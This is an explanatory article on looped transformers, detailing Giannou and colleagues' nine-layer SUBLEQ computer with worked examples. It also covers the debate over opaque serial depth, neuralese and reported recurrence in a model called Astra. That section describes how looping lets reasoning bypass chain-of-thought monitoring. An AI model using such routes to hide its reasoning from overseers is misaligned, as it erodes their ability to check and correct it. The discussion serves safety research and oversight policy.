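# Universal computation by small looped transformers, and what it means for limits on iteration

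## What a looped transformer is and what universal computation means

A looped transformer is a neural network that repeatedly applies a small group of layers to its own output, using the same weights on every pass. An ordinary transformer, the design behind most current language models, sends an input through its stack of layers once. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) wrote out the weights of a nine-layer transformer that, when looped, can run any computer program, given enough passes and memory. The weights are the same for every program. (Their designs for some other tasks, such as inverting a matrix, use thirteen layers.)

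A stack of layers that runs only once cannot run every program, whether it has nine layers or nine hundred. Looping the stack removes this limit without adding any weights. To see why, it helps to know what one layer does.

### Inside one layer

A transformer works on a list of positions. In a language model, each position holds a token (a word or a piece of one), which the network represents as a column of numbers. The network's weights are numbers that stay fixed while the model runs. Training usually sets them, but Giannou and colleagues set them by hand. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they change with the input.

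Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It scores every position against all the others, then gives each one a mixture of the others' contents, in which those with higher scores count for more. For instance, to choose between "is" and "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", a model needs to know that "keys", three words before "cabinet", is plural, and attention can fetch that information. The second part, the feed-forward network, transforms each position separately, using the same weights for all of them. It can do arithmetic or logic only on what a position already holds.

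In symbols, let $X$ be a table of numbers with $n$ columns, one per position, and $d$ rows. Giannou and colleagues define a layer by two equations:

$$A(X) = X + \sum_{h=1}^{H} V_h X\,\sigma\big((K_h X)^{\top} Q_h X\big)$$

$$f(X) = A(X) + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1 A(X) + b_1\big) + b_2$$

The first line is attention. The product of $K_h X$ and $Q_h X$ gives a score for every pair of positions, the function $\sigma$ (softmax) turns each column of scores into proportions that add up to one, and $V_h X$ is the content that the layer mixes in those proportions. The sum runs over $H$ "heads", which are separate attention operations working side by side. The second line is the feed-forward part: a multiplication by $W_1$, a function called ReLU that replaces negative numbers with zero, a multiplication by $W_2$, and two constant vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ that the layer adds to every column. Both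 lines begin with a copy of what was already there, so a layer edits the table and does not have to rebuild it. The letters $K$, $Q$, $V$, $W$ and $b$ are all weights, while $X$ is all activations. (Production models add normalising steps that these equations leave out.)

### Feeding the output back

The output of a layer has the same shape as its input: $n$ columns of $d$ numbers. That is why layers stack, and it is also why they can loop. Write $\mathsf{TF}(W; X)$ for the result of sending $X$ through a whole group of layers with weights $W$. A looped transformer repeats one instruction $T$ times:

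$$X \leftarrow \mathsf{TF}(W; X)$$

We call the group of layers the block, one application of the block a pass, and the number of passes $T$ the loop count. The state is the table $X$ that each pass outputs and the next pass takes as input. Any information kept between passes must be in the state, because the weights do not change during a run.

A looped transformer's layers can be counted in two ways. Stored layers are the ones with their own weights in the model file. The number of applied layers counts each stored layer once for every time it runs. A block of 9 stored layers that runs 1,000 times has 9,000 applied layers, but the file is no bigger than if the block ran once. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the safety debate about such designs, estimates that today's frontier models have "probably around 100" layers, each of which runs once for every token the model produces.

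Looping does not necessarily make a network deeper. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who replaces a 120-layer model with two passes through 60 layers. This halves the number of stored layers, but the model still applies 120. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) notes that a looped transformer with a fixed number of passes is an ordinary multi-layer transformer whose layers share weights. If the number of passes $T$ is fixed in advance, a tall enough stack of layers can do anything the loop can, so looping adds power only when $T$ can grow with the problem.

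In the scheme of Giannou and colleagues, the user supplies $T$. Dehghani and colleagues also tried a version in which the network computes, at each position, a running score that determines whether to stop there, up to a maximum number of steps.

### Turing machines and universality

The standard for "can run any program" comes from Alan Turing, who described a simple imaginary machine in 1936. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol from a finite alphabet, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many internal conditions (textbooks call them states, but they are different from the state of a looped transformer). For each condition and symbol under the head, a finite table of rules lists what to write, which way to move, and which condition to enter next or whether to halt.

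A table of three rules is enough to add one to a binary number. The machine starts in a condition named "carry", with its head on the rightmost digit. If it reads 1, it writes 0, moves one cell left and stays in "carry". If it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and halts. Given 1011 (eleven), the machine turns the last two 1s into 0s and the 0 before them into a 1, leaving 1100 (twelve). The same table works for numbers of any length, though longer numbers need more tape and can take more steps.

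This machine can do only one job, but Turing also showed that a single universal machine can do the job of any other. Its tape holds the other machine's rule table, written as a string of symbols, and that machine's input. The universal machine looks up the rules and carries them out one at a time. Its own table never changes and can be small. Yurii Rogozhin found a universal machine with four conditions and six symbols whose table has only 22 rules.

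This makes a universal network of nine layers less surprising. The weights correspond to the fixed table, the state to the tape, and the passes to the steps, though depending on the design, one step may take many passes or one pass may cover many steps. Giannou and colleagues prefer to compare their network with a computer's processor, which reads and writes memory one instruction at a time, but they warn readers not to rely too heavily on the comparison.

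A system is Turing complete, or capable of universal computation, if it can simulate any Turing machine and so run any program. This requires unlimited time, meaning that the number of steps isn't fixed beforehand, and unlimited memory, meaning that the tape can grow as needed. A machine with a fixed-length tape is much weaker. No physical computer has unlimited memory, so people who call a laptop Turing complete are ignoring this limit.

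The papers on looped transformers assume the same conditions. Giannou and colleagues call the one-instruction computer that their network imitates Turing complete "if given access to infinite memory". In their design, every position carries its own address in binary, so each column has to grow slightly taller as the number of positions rises. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, instead adds memory by adding one blank position to the state after every pass.

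Dehghani and colleagues argue that a standard transformer running once cannot be universal if the numbers inside it have finite precision. A standard transformer does more operations on a longer input, but it does the extra ones in parallel. The number it can do in sequence depends only on its number of layers. If a task requires each item of the input to wait for the result from the item before, a long enough input will need more layers than the transformer has.

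The illustration is a bit too strong, since some tasks that look sequential have shortcuts. Giannou and colleagues cite earlier work in which shallow transformers exactly reproduced certain step-by-step machines with fewer layers than the machines took steps. Such shortcuts cannot exist for every step-by-step machine unless some widely held beliefs in complexity theory are wrong, so the argument still holds for tasks that must be done one step after another.

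Universality is a claim about what a system could compute with the right weights and input. A universal system can still be far too slow for practical work, as Turing machines are. Universality also doesn't determine what a network will learn. Giannou and colleagues chose every weight themselves, and they caution that their method has nothing in common with how developers train real language models.

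Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every machine and every input, whether the machine will halt. This also applies to a looped network that can run every program and has no limit on its passes, so no general test can determine in advance whether it will finish.

In the 1990s, before the transformer existed, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that recurrent networks, which feed their own activations back in at each step, can simulate Turing machines. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) cites their 1992 paper, *On the computational power of neural nets*. In 2018 Dehghani and colleagues applied the loop to the transformer and argued that the looped model is universal "given sufficient memory". In 2023 Giannou and colleagues gave explicit weights for a looped transformer that works as a general-purpose machine.

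### Why people propose limits on size and depth

People who want AI systems that humans can read have reasons to prefer small, shallow ones. The preference for small networks with few components rests mostly on the intuition that fewer parts are easier to understand. For depth, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a careful argument. Current language models work through hard problems in a chain of thought, intermediate text that the model writes and then reads back. In a standard transformer, that text is the only route by which a result from a late layer can get back to an early one. A problem that needs a long run of dependent steps therefore forces the model to write out some of its reasoning, where a person or a monitoring program can look at it. Recurrence inside the network opens another route, so Brown-Cohen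 and colleagues conclude that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures. Limiting depth also helps, because it limits how far a model can get before it has to write something down.

Chain of thought is also a kind of loop. Musat notes that letting a transformer generate intermediate tokens makes it Turing complete too, with no other recurrence. So the objection to a looped transformer has to be about what it passes from one iteration to the next, rather than about iteration itself. Chain of thought passes on text, while a looped transformer passes on a large table of numbers that nobody yet knows how to read reliably.

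This became a public dispute in September 2026, after *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its model Astra on a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) described worries that Astra was a step towards opaque reasoning. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who called the news, if true, possibly "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded within hours that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reproduces his statement.

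His answer was about depth and doesn't settle whether Astra loops. Sheffield and colleagues add that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. They ask developers to track and report depth but do not propose a cap.

Anyone who wants a cap has to decide what to count. In an ordinary transformer, a limit on stored layers also limits how many layers run in sequence before the next word comes out. This isn't true of a looped transformer, where a nine-layer block would satisfy almost any limit on stored layers but could still run for 9,000 applied layers or nine million. Sheffield and colleagues define the depth of a looped transformer as the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of passes, so a cap on depth by their measure also caps the number of passes. Looping makes it uncertain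 whether limits on the stored network restrain such a system at all, or whether only a limit on the number of passes can.

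## How a fixed block of layers runs any program

Giannou and colleagues could fit a universal machine into nine layers because they put the program in the input instead of the weights. The user writes the program next to the data it works on, as programmers did with punched cards on early computers. On each pass, the block finds the next instruction in the state, fetches the numbers it refers to, does some arithmetic, stores the result and computes which instruction to run after it. A longer program takes up more columns of the state and usually needs more passes, but it runs on the same layers.

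### A computer with one instruction

Ordinary processors have hundreds of kinds of instruction, and anyone building a processor by hand out of attention and ReLU wants as few as possible. One is enough. In 1988 Farhad Mavaddat and Behrooz Parhami showed that a programmer can rewrite any computer program using a single well-chosen instruction. The looped transformer uses a variant called SUBLEQ, for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". Each SUBLEQ instruction lists three addresses, $u$, $v$ and $w$, and has two effects:

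$$\text{mem}[v] \leftarrow \text{mem}[v] - \text{mem}[u]$$

$$\text{if } \text{mem}[v] \le 0, \text{ go to instruction } w; \text{ otherwise go to the next instruction}$$

Here $\text{mem}[u]$ means the number at address $u$. Every other operation has to be built from these two lines. A program sets a location to zero by subtracting it from itself. It adds a number by subtracting the negative of that number. It jumps unconditionally by subtracting a location that holds zero from itself, because a result of zero always triggers the jump. Hobbyists have written a compiler that turns a simplified form of C into SUBLEQ, and an operating system with a media player and a paint program.

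In standard SUBLEQ, the instructions sit in the same memory as the data, so a program can rewrite its own instructions while it runs. Giannou and colleagues keep the two separate, which rules out self-modifying code, as *ALTA* (2024), a paper on compiling programs into transformer weights, points out. Giannou and colleagues prove that the machine is still universal with this restriction. They start from the Minsky machine, a universal machine that has only counters and two kinds of instruction. One adds 1 to a counter, and the other jumps if a counter is at zero and otherwise subtracts 1 from it.

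SUBLEQ can imitate both. Adding 1 is the same as subtracting −1. To test a counter for zero, the program subtracts 0 from it, which leaves the counter alone but triggers the jump if it isn't positive. (The translation in the paper spends five SUBLEQ instructions on the test and the subtraction, because it also allows for counters that have gone negative.)

### Scratchpad, memory and commands

The first few columns of the input are a scratchpad, where all the arithmetic happens. The next columns are the memory, and each holds one integer. The remaining columns hold the commands, with one instruction in each.

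A program that adds 3 and 4 makes a convenient example, and it fits in ten columns:

| Column | Part | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | scratchpad | address of the next instruction, plus working space |
| 2, 3 | memory | the constants 0 and −1 |
| 4 | memory | $a = 3$ |
| 5 | memory | $b = 4$ |
| 6 | memory | $z = 0$ |
| 7 | commands | (4, 6, 8), meaning $z \leftarrow z - a$ |
| 8 | commands | (6, 5, 9), meaning $b \leftarrow b - z$ |
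| 9 | commands | (6, 6, 10), meaning $z \leftarrow z - z$ |
| 10 | commands | (2, 3, 10), the end of the program |

The addresses are column numbers. Column 7 holds the instruction to subtract the number in column 4 from the number in column 6, then go to column 8 if the result is zero or less. Column 8 comes next anyway, so this jump makes no difference.

Attention, as defined by the equation for a layer, compares the contents of columns without using their positions, so the network can find column 7 only if that column contains its own number. Giannou and colleagues therefore attach a position code to every column. The code is the column's number in binary, with −1 in place of 0. Seven is 0111 in binary, so column 7 carries the code (−1, +1, +1, +1). Ten columns need four-digit codes, and $n$ columns need codes of about $\log_2 n$ digits.

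The addresses inside instructions and the program counter use the same codes. The program counter is the scratchpad entry that records which instruction is next, and in the example it initially holds the code for 7.

The integers in memory are also strings of +1 and −1, in two's complement, the standard computer format for signed numbers. In a four-digit number, the leading digit stands for −8 instead of +8, and the others stand for 4, 2 and 1 as usual. So 0011 is 3, and 1101 is −8 + 4 + 1, or −3. With $N$ digits, the machine handles integers from $-2^{N-1}+1$ to $2^{N-1}-1$, or −7 to 7 for four digits.

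### Attention as a memory lookup

Suppose the scratchpad holds the code for 7 and the network has to find the column with that number. Attention scores a pair of columns by multiplying their entries together, one by one, and adding up the products. For two identical codes every product is +1, because $(+1)(+1)$ and $(-1)(-1)$ are both 1. The score is then the length of the code, four in the example. Each digit in which two codes differ contributes −1 instead of +1 and so lowers the score by two:

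$$p_i^{\top} p_j = \log_2 n - 2 \times (\text{number of digits in which } i \text{ and } j \text{ differ})$$

The score is therefore highest where the addresses match, and every other column scores at least 2 lower. For the code of 7, column 7 scores 4. Columns 3, 5 and 6, which each differ from 7 in one binary digit, score 2, and column 8 (binary 1000), which differs in every digit, scores −4.

Softmax turns these scores into proportions. Unscaled, the scores give column 7 only about 69 per cent of the weight among columns 2 to 10, so the network would fetch a blend of several columns. Giannou and colleagues therefore multiply every score by a constant $\lambda$ before the softmax, which gives a wrong column at most $e^{-2\lambda}$ times the weight of the right one. With $\lambda = 5$, column 7 gets 99.99 per cent of the weight, so the network copies its contents almost exactly. A larger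 $\lambda$ brings the figure arbitrarily close to 100. They call $\lambda$ the temperature, though most authors use that word for its inverse.

This lookup is slow because the attention layer compares the pointer with every column of the state, whereas a processor goes straight to the address. Giannou and colleagues estimate that the computation for attention falls from order $n^2 d$ to order $nd$ if only the scratchpad columns attend to the whole input, but the computation for each instruction still grows with the size of the memory.

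### Reading and writing

A read copies the column at a given address into the scratchpad, and a write copies from the scratchpad to a given address. Each takes one layer and one attention head, and both use the same attention. They differ only in which columns the feed-forward part allows to change.

Take the read first. Let $s$ be whatever is in the scratchpad now and $m$ the contents of the column the network wants. There is a complication, because the scratchpad column holds a copy of the address it is looking for. It therefore matches its own search just as well as the target does. Softmax splits the weight equally between the two, and what arrives in a spare row of the scratchpad is the average, $h = (s+m)/2$. The feed-forward part can recover $m$ from this, since $s + 2(h - s) = m$. In full:

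$$s \leftarrow s + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2(h-s) - C(1-e)\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2(s-h) - C(1-e)\big)$$

The entry $e$ is 1 in scratchpad columns and 0 everywhere else, and $C$ is a large constant. In the scratchpad, the terms with $C$ vanish. One of the two ReLUs then passes the difference through, depending on its sign, and $s$ becomes $m$. In every other column, $-C$ makes both ReLUs output zero, so nothing changes. The network needs this switch because a feed-forward layer applies the same weights to all columns and could not otherwise treat the scratchpad differently.

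In the same attention step, the addressed memory column's position code matches itself and the pointer in the scratchpad, so the column also receives the average $h$. For a write, the feed-forward part reverses the switch so that only columns with $e = 0$ can change, and replaces $m$ with $m + 2(h - m) = s$. Memory columns that the pointer doesn't address stay the same, because each matches only itself, receives its own contents back, and computes a difference of zero.

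### Adding in binary

The network also has to add, both to subtract and to advance the program counter. In right-to-left addition, a carry can pass through every digit, as in the binary sum 0111 + 0001 = 1000. If each carry took a layer, longer numbers would need more layers. Giannou and colleagues compute all the digits at once with a single feed-forward network.

They use the fact that the $i$-th digit of a sum, counting from the right, depends only on the last $i$ digits of the two numbers. Let $t$ be the sum of those two endings, read as ordinary integers. Computing $t$ is only a weighted sum of digits, which the matrix $W_1$ can do. The digit in question is 1 if $t$ lies between $2^{i-1}$ and $2^i - 1$, or between $3\cdot 2^{i-1}$ and $2^{i+1}-1$, and is otherwise 0. Two ReLUs make a step that checks whether $t$ has reached some whole number $k$:

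$$g_k(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}(t-k+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t-k)$$

This is 0 for every integer below $k$ and 1 from $k$ upwards. Three such steps produce the digit:

$$c_i = g_{2^{i-1}}(t) - g_{2^{i}}(t) + g_{3\cdot 2^{i-1}}(t)$$

When the program counter moves from 7 to 8, the network adds 0111 and 0001. For the leftmost digit, $t = 7 + 1 = 8$, which reaches the threshold of 8 but not those of 16 or 24, so the digit is 1. For the next digit, the endings are 111 and 001, so $t$ is again 8, but the thresholds are now 4, 8 and 12. The sum reaches the first two, so the digit is $1 - 1 + 0 = 0$. The other two digits come out as 0 in the same way, so the counter becomes 1000, and the carry passes through three digits without requiring extra layers.

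Each digit uses six ReLUs, plus two more to cancel the copy of the old value that every layer adds to its output. Longer numbers need a wider network, but not a deeper one.

Subtraction takes three layers. The first flips every digit of $r$ and the second adds 1, which gives $-r$ in two's complement. The third adds $-r$ to the other number. Flipping a digit $b$ that is +1 or −1 takes one ReLU, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-b) - 1$. Attention would interfere with these steps, so Giannou and colleagues switch it off in each layer by setting its matrix $V$ to zero.

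### The conditional jump

Without a conditional jump, the machine could only run its instructions from top to bottom and stop. Jumping back lets a short program run for a long time, and making the jump depend on a result lets the program stop when that result meets a given condition.

The network first has to find out whether the result of the subtraction is zero or less. Let $b_N$ be the leading digit of the result and $b_1$ the last, each +1 or −1. The number is negative exactly when $b_N = +1$, and it is zero exactly when all $N$ digits are −1, which makes their sum $-N$. Two ReLUs cover both cases:

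$$\text{flag} = \mathrm{ReLU}(b_N) + \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\Big)$$

For −3, which is 1101, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. For 0, the first term is 0 and the second is $1 - 4 + 4 = 1$. For 7, which is 0111, both terms are 0. So the flag is 1 when the machine should jump and 0 when it should carry on. (Both versions of the paper print $1+N$ in the second term. This must be a misprint, because the flag would then never be 0.)

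The network now has two candidate addresses: $p_{PC+1}$, the address after the current one, and $p_w$, the jump target listed in the instruction. It chooses between them with

$$p_{\text{next}} = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(p_{PC+1} - \text{flag}\big) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(p_w - (1 - \text{flag})\big) - 1$$

where each subtraction applies to every digit of the code. Suppose the flag is 0. The second ReLU receives digits of $p_w$ with 1 taken off each, so it sees only 0 and −2 and outputs nothing. The first ReLU receives $p_{PC+1}$ untouched. It turns +1 into 1 and −1 into 0, and doubling and subtracting 1 restores the original digits. If the flag is 1, the two terms swap roles and $p_w$ comes out. Neither case involves a decision in any richer sense. The network computes both addresses every time and lets the flag cancel one of them.

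### One instruction per pass

A full SUBLEQ instruction chains these parts together. The first layer reads the instruction at the program counter into the scratchpad. The second reads both numbers that the instruction refers to at the same time, which is why the design needs two heads. Three layers subtract, one writes the result back to memory, and three more compute the flag and the next address. A last layer removes the small errors left by softmax by rounding each entry of the state to −1, 0 or +1, whichever is nearest. This works as long as no error reaches one half, because every entry should be one of those three values.

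These steps add up to ten layers, as in the version that Giannou and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Their earlier preprint gives nine. The difference seems to come from a remark in the preprint that part of the subtraction can share a layer with the preceding read. Most people quote nine, but the argument doesn't depend on which number is right.

The width, meaning the number of rows in the state, is $8\log_2 n + 3N + 1$, or $O(\log n + N)$ for $n$ columns and $N$-digit integers. The ten-column example with four-digit integers has 45 rows. Neither the number of layers nor the number of heads depends on $n$, on $N$ or on the length of the program. (The published version states the width as $O(\log n + \log N)$, but the matrix printed beneath it has $3N$ rows for the integers.)

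Nine isn't a minimum either. *ALTA* gives a SUBLEQ interpreter that needs only three layers per instruction and also allows self-modifying code.

The program also needs a way to stop, because the block runs for as many passes as the user requests, whether or not the work is done. Giannou and colleagues solve this by ending the program with an instruction that repeats forever without changing anything. In the example, this is column 10, with the addresses (2, 3, 10). It subtracts the constant 0 from the constant −1, which leaves −1, and because −1 is below zero, it jumps to column 10 again. A user who doesn't know how long a program will take can therefore request more passes than it needs and still find the right answer in memory at the end, but requesting too few leaves the calculation unfinished.

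### Three plus four

The example program can now run. SUBLEQ has no addition, so the program makes −3 first and then subtracts it from 4.

In the first pass, the program counter is 7. The block fetches the instruction (4, 6, 8) from column 7, then fetches 3 from column 4 and 0 from column 6. To subtract, it flips the bits of 0011 to get 1100, adds 1 to get 1101, and adds that to 0000. The result, 1101, represents −3, and the block writes it to column 6. The leading digit is +1, so the flag is 1 and the block sets the program counter to the jump address, 8.

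In the second pass, the block fetches −3 from column 6 and 4 from column 5. To subtract −3, it flips the bits of 1101 to get 0010, then adds 1 to get 0011. The sum 0100 + 0011 is 0111, which is 7. The flag is 0 this time, so the program counter increases by one to 9. The third pass sets $z$ back to zero so that a longer program could reuse it later.

| Pass | Instruction | $a$ | $b$ | $z$ | Flag | Next column |
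|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 3 | 4 | 0 | – | 7 |
| 1 | $z \leftarrow z - a$ | 3 | 4 | −3 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | $b \leftarrow b - z$ | 3 | 7 | −3 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | $z \leftarrow z - z$ | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | end | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

After three passes, column 5 holds 7. The block's nine stored layers have each run three times, making 27 applied layers (or 30 if the block is counted as ten layers).

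Computing 3 + 4 this way takes three full passes through the block, because the program can only use the block's adder through SUBLEQ. The adder is part of the feed-forward network that advances the program counter, and it could have added the two numbers in one layer. A general machine usually needs more steps to do a job than hardware built for that job.

### Multiplying without a bigger block

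Addition uses each instruction once, so it doesn't show what the loop is good for. Multiplication does. To compute $x \times y$ for a positive whole number $y$, a program can add $x$ to a running total $r$ and repeat until it has done so $y$ times. It needs a counter $k$, and since SUBLEQ jumps on zero or less, the convenient choice is to start $k$ at $1 - y$ and count upwards. Giannou and colleagues count iterations in much the same way in their program for inverting a matrix. With $z$ and $r$ starting at 0, the program is:

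```
1.  z = z - x
2.  r = r - z
3.  k = k - (-1);  if k <= 0, go to 2
4.  end
```

The first instruction stores $-x$ in $z$. The second subtracts $z$ from $r$, which adds $x$ to $r$. The third adds 1 to the counter and jumps back to the second instruction if the counter is zero or less. For 6 × 7, the counter starts at −6 and $r$ goes 6, 12, 18 and so on. When $r$ reaches 42, the counter reaches 1 and the program ends.

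The first instruction runs once and the other two run $y$ times each, so the program takes $1 + 2y$ passes. For 6 × 7 that is 15 passes, or 135 applied layers. For 6 × 700 it is 1,401 passes, or 12,609 applied layers. Both calculations use the same program and the same block, provided that the block's rows allow for integers as large as 4,200 (14 digits are enough). The program takes no more instructions than the addition program, and one more column of memory. Counting the stored layers, the weights or the lines of the program would not distinguish the 15-pass calculation from the 1,401-pass one, because their inputs differ only in the starting value of a counter.

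Repeated addition is an inefficient way to multiply. A program that worked through $y$ one binary digit at a time, as in long multiplication, would need a number of passes that grows with the number of digits in $y$ rather than with $y$ itself. So the number of passes depends on the efficiency of the program as well as on the task.

### A richer instruction

It also depends on what the block can do in one pass. Giannou and colleagues generalise SUBLEQ into an instruction called FLEQ, which replaces the subtraction with a choice from a menu of functions:

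$$\text{mem}[c] \leftarrow f_m(\text{mem}[a], \text{mem}[b]); \qquad \text{if } \text{mem}[\text{flag}] \le 0, \text{ go to instruction } p$$

The number $m$ in the instruction picks the function, and the inputs can be single numbers, vectors or matrices. Each available function is a small transformer with its own rows in the scratchpad. In every pass, the network copies the inputs into function $m$'s rows, runs all the functions in parallel, and reads the result from function $m$'s rows.

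Because the functions run in parallel, the depth of the block depends only on the deepest of them. If function $i$ needs $l_i$ layers, the whole block needs $9 + \max_i l_i$. Adding a function makes the block wider, but deeper only if that function needs more layers than the others. A pocket calculator with addition, subtraction, multiplication, percentages, reciprocals and square roots needs 12 layers, because none of those functions takes more than three. Matrix transposition takes four, so adding it raises the total to 13, which is the depth of the block that inverts matrices.

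Some of these functions require attention to do things it wasn't designed for. Multiplying two matrices means taking the dot product of every column of one with every column of the other, which is how attention scores pairs of columns. The softmax then distorts these products by exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total. To limit the distortion, Giannou and colleagues shrink every score $x$ by a tiny factor $c$, so that $e^{cx}$ is very nearly $1 + cx$, and add dummy columns whose scores are so large that they fix the total almost completely. The output is close to $1 + cx$ divided by a known constant, from which the feed-forward part can recover $x$.

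To compute square roots and reciprocals, each attention head acts as a sigmoid (a smooth step from 0 to 1), and the sum of many sigmoids approximates the function over a limited range of inputs. The error in a reciprocal, for instance, shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$ as the number of heads $m$ grows.

With this menu the programs become short. To invert a matrix $A$, the machine runs Newton's method, which starts from a rough guess $X_0$ and improves it by repeating

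$$X_{i+1} = X_i\,(2I - A X_i)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For ordinary numbers this is easy to follow. To find 1/4 from a first guess of 0.1, the method gives 0.16, then 0.2176, then 0.2458, then 0.2499. Each round takes six FLEQ instructions (two multiplications, a subtraction, a transposition, one step of the counter and a jump), so it costs six passes, or 78 applied layers. More accuracy takes more rounds on the same 13 layers.

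Power iteration, a method for finding a matrix's dominant eigenvector, works similarly. The program repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix, which turns it towards the direction that the matrix stretches most, and then scales it to length one. The scaling requires dividing by a square root. For this step, Giannou and colleagues use a second Newton loop instead of the available square-root function. The loop takes more passes but avoids the function's approximation error.

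The third 13-layer design trains a model. Gradient descent, the standard method for fitting neural networks, adjusts a model's weights a little at a time in whatever direction reduces its error. For a linear model with weights $\mathbf{w}$, a data point $\mathbf{x}$ with correct answer $y$, and a step size $\eta$, the adjustment is

$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} - \eta\,(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} - y)\,\mathbf{x}$$

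The program takes ten instructions for each data point. Three of them move pointers to the next data point by editing the addresses inside other instructions. The SUBLEQ version does not allow this kind of self-modification. Giannou and colleagues note that a longer program, with a separate copy of the relevant lines for each data point, would not need to modify itself.

They also write a program that trains a network with one hidden layer by backpropagation, which works out how each weight contributed to the error. In both cases, the memory columns hold the model being trained. Its weights are activations of the transformer, so they change from pass to pass while the transformer's own weights stay fixed. Training a deeper model would take a longer program and more passes through the same 13 layers.

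*Loom* (2026), a later design for a computer made of transformer layers, classes this construction and several that built on it as single-instruction machines. FLEQ is formally a single instruction, but it can perform any of a list of operations.

### Weights that nobody trained

Giannou and colleagues suggest that large language models such as GPT-3 might contain similar subroutines, which a prompt could call much as a program calls a function. They urge caution about this idea, because they set their weights by hand and developers don't make language models that way. The construction doesn't show that any model in use has anything like a program counter.

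The appendix to the published version lists other gaps. Giannou and colleagues had not tested the efficiency of their designs experimentally, and they expect that running an algorithm through the transformer may be less efficient than running it directly. They had not thoroughly analysed the effects of limited numerical precision. The input has to follow a rigid layout, with commands and memory kept apart. They also did not know how to combine a hand-written transformer with a trained one.

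## How few parameters suffice and where the program is kept

Since Giannou and colleagues published their SUBLEQ machine, other researchers have built looped networks that also run programs but use different designs. Liang, Sha and colleagues (2024), in *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers*, used 23 feed-forward layers and no attention. *Loom* keeps attention and implements 22 kinds of instruction in eight layers.

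| Design | Layers | Width | Instructions | Passes per instruction | Cost of a pass grows like | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giannou and colleagues | 9 or 10 | 105 | SUBLEQ | 1 | $n^2 d$ | about 1.5 million (estimate) |
| Liang and colleagues | 23 | about 45,000 | SUBLEQ | 8 | $n \log n$ | 30 to 100 million (estimate) |
| *Loom* | 8 | 155 | SUBLEQ and 21 others | 1 | $n^2 d$ | 4.7 million |

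All three rows assume eight-bit integers. For the two transformers, $n$ is the number of columns in the state (1,024 here) and $d$ is the width. For the network without attention, $n$ is the number of entries in the whole state, which here has room for as many instructions (928) and numbers (64) as Loom can hold.

### Counting the weights

Giannou and colleagues don't count their parameters, but their layout allows a rough estimate. If each layer has two attention heads and a feed-forward part four times as wide as the state, it has about $14d^2$ weights for a state of width $d$. Ten layers of width 105 then have about 1.5 million weights, most of them zero. The estimate grows slowly with memory because the width depends on the logarithm of the number of columns. With 1,024 times as many columns, the width is only 185 and the estimate is 4.8 million.

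Loom gets more operations out of fewer layers by making them all share one layer that subtracts. An earlier layer prepares two numbers whose difference is the right answer. For addition, it changes the sign of one number, and for copying, it pairs the number with zero. Each instruction still consists of three addresses, as in SUBLEQ. The first 32 columns are scratchpad, which SUBLEQ instructions don't need to address, so a first address below 32 can serve as the code for one of the other operations.

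The extra operations shorten programs. One writes to an address the program has just computed, which cuts a Sudoku solver from 1,085 instructions to 284 and lets it fit into a smaller state, because the solver no longer needs a separate branch for every element of an array. Loom also multiplies any two eight-bit numbers in 24 passes, whereas the repeated addition described in the previous section takes 201 passes to multiply by 100.

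A compiler translates a subset of the C language into Loom's instructions, and the demonstrations include a playable Snake game and a simple shooting game. An ordinary interpreter that bypasses the transformer gave identical results on every program tested. But the transformer is slow. Each pass takes about 10 milliseconds on a good consumer graphics card, and the shooting game needs about 500 passes, or about five seconds, per update.

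Loom's total of 4.7 million overstates what the machine needs. About 99.9 per cent of its weights are zero, and the others take only 27 distinct values. One version of the program skips the zeros and runs on roughly 8,000 weights. It takes about 22 bits to say where in the network each of these belongs and 5 bits to say which of the 27 values it has, so a file of about 27 kilobytes could describe the whole computer. (The total also grows with memory, from 4.7 million parameters for 1,024 columns to 9.0 million for 2,048. This is probably because Loom stores separate biases for every column, which the design of Giannou and colleagues does not.)

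### Doing without attention

The 23 layers in Liang and colleagues' network are simpler than transformer layers, since each is one matrix multiplication followed by ReLU. Two layers read the instruction, two read the numbers it refers to, seven subtract, two write the result, six advance the program counter and four select the next address.

This network receives the whole state as one long list of numbers instead of as columns. For a list of 45,000 entries, each layer is a 45,000 × 45,000 matrix, and 23 such matrices have about 47 billion weights. Liang and colleagues reduce this by observing that each layer leaves most of the state unchanged, so its matrix can be written as the identity plus a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. That brings the total down to somewhere between 30 and 100 million weights, depending on how thin those two matrices are.

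In the network without attention, the total number of parameters grows slightly faster than the memory. In a transformer, attention applies the same weights to every column, so extra columns need no weights of their own. A limit on parameters would therefore limit the first network's memory but hardly affect that of the SUBLEQ transformer.

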